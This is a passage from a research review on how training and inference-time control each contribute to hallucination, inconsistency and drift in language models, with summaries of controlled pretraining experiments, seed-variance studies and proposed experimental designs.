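
The average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation.

The order matters because either change could fix some of the same questions. Suppose there are 100 questions, and neither change spoils an answer that was already right. Of the 40 questions that the original model gets wrong, only better training would fix 5, only control would fix 10, and either one would fix another 15. Neither would fix the last 10. Whichever change comes first gets credit for the 15 questions that both can fix. The Shapley value gives each change credit for 7.5 of them, but this is a convention, because nothing in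 the four error rates makes an even split more correct than any other.

Fixing some failures requires changes to both training and inference. For example, a model may need both a search tool and training in how to call it. If the error rate were 40% with neither change or with only one, and 10% with both, each change would have a Shapley value of 15 percentage points, even though neither lowers the error rate alone.

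The apparent overlap also depends on whether reductions in error are measured in percentage points or as proportions. In the main example, better training halves the error rate without control and cuts it by a third with control. If each change always removed the same proportion of errors, the combined rate would be 7.5%, close to the actual 10%. The two changes are therefore nearly independent as proportions, even though they overlap heavily in percentage points. For this reason, researchers should report all four error rates. A developer who already has the control structure mainly needs to know that better training would remove 5 more percentage points.

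### Pretraining on invented people

The cleanest way to study pretraining is to train a model on invented facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) used short biographies of 100,000 fictional people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, and a model can learn her birthday only from text that states it.

*How do language models learn facts?*, by Zucchet and colleagues, adapted this method to follow models with 44 million weights through pretraining. Each invented person had six attributes, including a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the models on new wordings of the biographies and on 16,000 people who did not appear in the training text.

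The models first learned how common each answer was overall, such as which cities were frequent birthplaces. They then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the training data. They next began to learn facts about individuals, and at about the same time became overconfident about people who were not in the data. For those people, they gave particular wrong answers higher probability than a model using only the overall frequencies would have, though lower than they gave the right answers for people in the data.

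Zucchet and colleagues read the probabilities directly and did no post-training, so neither decoding, a long context, nor post-training could have caused this overconfidence. The result also goes beyond Kalai and colleagues' theorem, in which a well-calibrated model guesses the missing birthdays but need not favor any one date. But the biographies never said that a fact was unknown, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining on such statements would have helped.

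*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) found a similar pattern with random strings, which contain no misleading associations for a model to learn. Small transformers trained to recognize one set of strings also gave high confidence to some strings outside it. The paper attributes this to limited memory.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that further training on new people quickly damaged what the model knew about the old ones. Further training on people the model had seldom seen before raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the same sudden damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* uses a helpful control for such experiments, a group of test facts that its models learn alongside the other known facts but that later training never uses. If accuracy on the test facts drops only when the later training contains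 unknown facts, the unknown facts must be responsible.

### Changing how often facts appear

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns varied the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. They kept the number of statements and the method of generating text the same. As the share of facts appearing once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50%.

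They then fine-tuned transformers on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. But in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repeating examples late increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Because the same change can help one kind of model and harm another, "better training" is too vague to be a factor in an experiment.

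*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* comes closer to a crossed design. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the share of training facts that appeared only once, then tested the resulting models with different sampling methods and reasoning budgets. The models proposed chemical formulas or changes to DNA sequences, and the researchers counted correct answers that became known only after the training data ended. Raising the share of facts seen once led to more of these discoveries under every sampling method and reasoning budget they tried.

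The effect of training in this experiment did not depend on a single decoding rule, but the experiment measured discoveries rather than falsehoods. The paper's theory links the two. If each plausible new statement has a probability γ of being true, a model produces γ ÷ (1 − γ) discoveries for each false statement of that kind, which is one to one when γ is 50% and one to nine when it is 10%. Reducing the share of facts that appear only once in the training data could therefore make a model more reliable about birthdays but less useful for finding new materials.

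### Training the same model again

Two training runs with the same data and recipe can produce different models, because each run starts from random weights and processes the documents in a random order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this variation with ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across runs, apart from two unusual runs at the largest size.

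The runs agreed much less on individual questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On a four-option test where chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62.5% of the questions. So models with the same data, recipe and average accuracy can differ on more than a third of their answers. Some errors therefore come from chance differences in training that neither the data nor the inference settings explain. This variation between models is distinct from output instability, which concerns a single model.

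The random seed used in training seems to affect rare material most. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models agreed more closely on common tokens than on rare ones. Late in training, larger models became more alike again, but the smallest never did.

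How much seeds matter also depends on what researchers measure. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights from three seeds, and the average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. An extra training stage added between 1.7 and 1.9 points for each seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the training data was in the same order.

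Results can vary even more between fine-tuning runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights three times, with different random seeds, to reason in Greek. All three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of replies without an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. The differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested.

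Comparing one model from each training recipe is risky because the difference may come from the random seed. Suppose the seed alone shifts a model's hallucination rate by a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single models would then have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a 5-point improvement could easily be luck. With five models per recipe, the standard deviation of the difference between the recipes' average rates falls to about 1.9 points. Asking the same two models more questions would not reduce the variation between seeds.

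### Comparing errors with open training data

Most researchers cannot afford to repeatedly pretrain models the size of current chatbots. A cheaper method is to take models whose training data is public and check whether they make more errors about facts that appear less often in that data.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on OLMo 2 models, whose developers published the whole training text. They wrote four-option questions about names that appeared in that text either very often or exactly once. They also varied the prompt by adding five worked examples. They measured consistency as the average share of repeated answers that match the model's most common choice.

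| Model and prompt | Accuracy, frequent names | Accuracy, names seen once | Consistency, frequent names | Consistency, names seen once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no examples | 86.5% | 53.6% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| 7B, five examples | 88.8% | 63.3% | 96.0% | 81.9% |
| 32B, no examples | 92.2% | 68.2% | 97.0% | 82.5% |
| 32B, five examples | 92.1% | 67.7% | 96.4% | 79.4% |

Answers about names seen once were less accurate and less consistent in every row, which suggests that training data affect instability as well as hallucination. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the smaller model's accuracy on these names by almost 10 points but did not help the larger model.

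But the researchers did not assign the frequencies, so names that appear once may come from more obscure subjects with harder questions. Their search for exact names would also miss a passage that calls someone "the senator". Ye and colleagues' claim that neither size nor prompting can overcome a lack of exposure is harder to assess, because their main set of unseen questions excluded any that one of the models had answered correctly in an open-ended version. They acknowledge that this biases the set toward failure.

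*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) solved part of the search problem by labeling the people, places and other entities in Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team". The team then trained 12 models of up to 1 billion weights on the labeled text. Accuracy was most closely correlated with how often the subject and the answer appeared in the same passage, and less with how popular the subject was. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer shared at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer ones. Because all the models read the same text, varying their size is a real intervention, but the link between a fact's frequency and accuracy is only a correlation.

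*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that, when the answer was not in a supplied passage, prompts made of word sequences common in the training text led to fewer hallucinations on average.

For models with closed data, researchers have to estimate frequency. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted the equation

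quality = σ(α × log₁₀ P + β × log₁₀ S + γ)

Here *P* is the number of weights, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variance across 16 models, and 74% to 94% within single model families.

All 16 models received the same prompt at a temperature of zero, so the experiment could detect almost no effect of inference. The 60% is therefore not a measure of training's share of the responsibility for false references. An experiment with one model and many prompts would instead understate the effect of training.

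### What each position would predict

Few researchers hold that only training or only inference matters, but the strong versions of the two positions make different predictions:

| Failure | Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Training | Repeating facts in pretraining or rewarding abstention reduces falsehoods under every prompt and temperature | Differently trained models hallucinate equally often under the same conditions |
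| Hallucination | Inference | Structure that adds no facts removes most falsehoods without withholding many right answers | Falsehoods fall only when the structure adds facts or makes the model decline more questions |
| Instability | Training | Models trained on more examples of a fact agree with themselves more often at the same temperature | Agreement changes with decoding and context but not with training |
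| Instability | Inference | Fixed decoding and a standard prompt format make every model's answers stable | Harmless rewordings still change answers, and only training reduces the effect |
| Drift | Training | Models trained to wait for missing details stay on task without reminders | This training has no effect on new tasks |
| Drift | Inference | Reorganizing the context, with no new facts, restores full performance in every model | A large loss remains, or its size depends mainly on how developers trained the model |

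The controlled training experiments above all concern facts, so they provide little evidence about drift. A useful experiment could fine-tune several copies of one base model on the same tasks. The assistant in the training examples would ask for missing details for half of the copies, while for the rest it would guess and correct itself later. Each copy would then complete Laban and colleagues' split-up conversations in three forms: unchanged, with the model's old replies replaced by "Acknowledged", and with all the user's information in one message.

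If only the copies trained to guess got lost, and removing their old replies helped them, training would have created the habit of guessing, and the context would have let earlier guesses harm later replies. If both groups got lost equally often and recovered equally well, this difference in training would not be the cause, though some other kind of training might still help.

### What could distort the results

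Closed training data is the most obvious obstacle. Outsiders can vary the prompt and the harness of a commercial model, but they can't vary one part of its training or count how often a fact appeared in the training data. WikiProfile, for example, has to assume that developers trained on its Wikipedia pages. Open models make a full crossed design possible, but they are weaker than the leading commercial models, and the two may fail in different ways.

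Control structures often add information, as CogniConsole may have done. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods that have the same information and answer a similar share of the questions. Otherwise, a system could seem more accurate just because it declines the hard questions.

Experimenters also need to decide what counts as control. Messing treats different agent harnesses as variants of the prompt. In such an analysis, the benefit of a better harness would appear as an effect of prompting unless the researchers made the harness a separate factor.

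Grading errors can make an effect appear where none exists. *Beyond Questions* (2026) used a language model to compare statements with passages from a reference collection. A tested model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata. The grader did not accept this because the passages it received gave the location only as Kolkata. Of the statements the grader classed as neither supported nor contradicted, it marked down 19% explicitly because the passages did not state the fact outright.

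Grading mistakes can distort the comparison if they are more common in some conditions than others, which can happen because control structures change how answers look. Suppose a plain model and a structured one are both wrong 20% of the time, and the grader catches every error. If it also rejects 15% of the plain model's right answers but only 5% of the structured model's, because those have neat citations, the measured error rates will be 32% and 24%. The structure would seem to remove a quarter of the errors without correcting any. To detect this, people who don't know which system wrote each answer should check a sample from every combination of training and inference.
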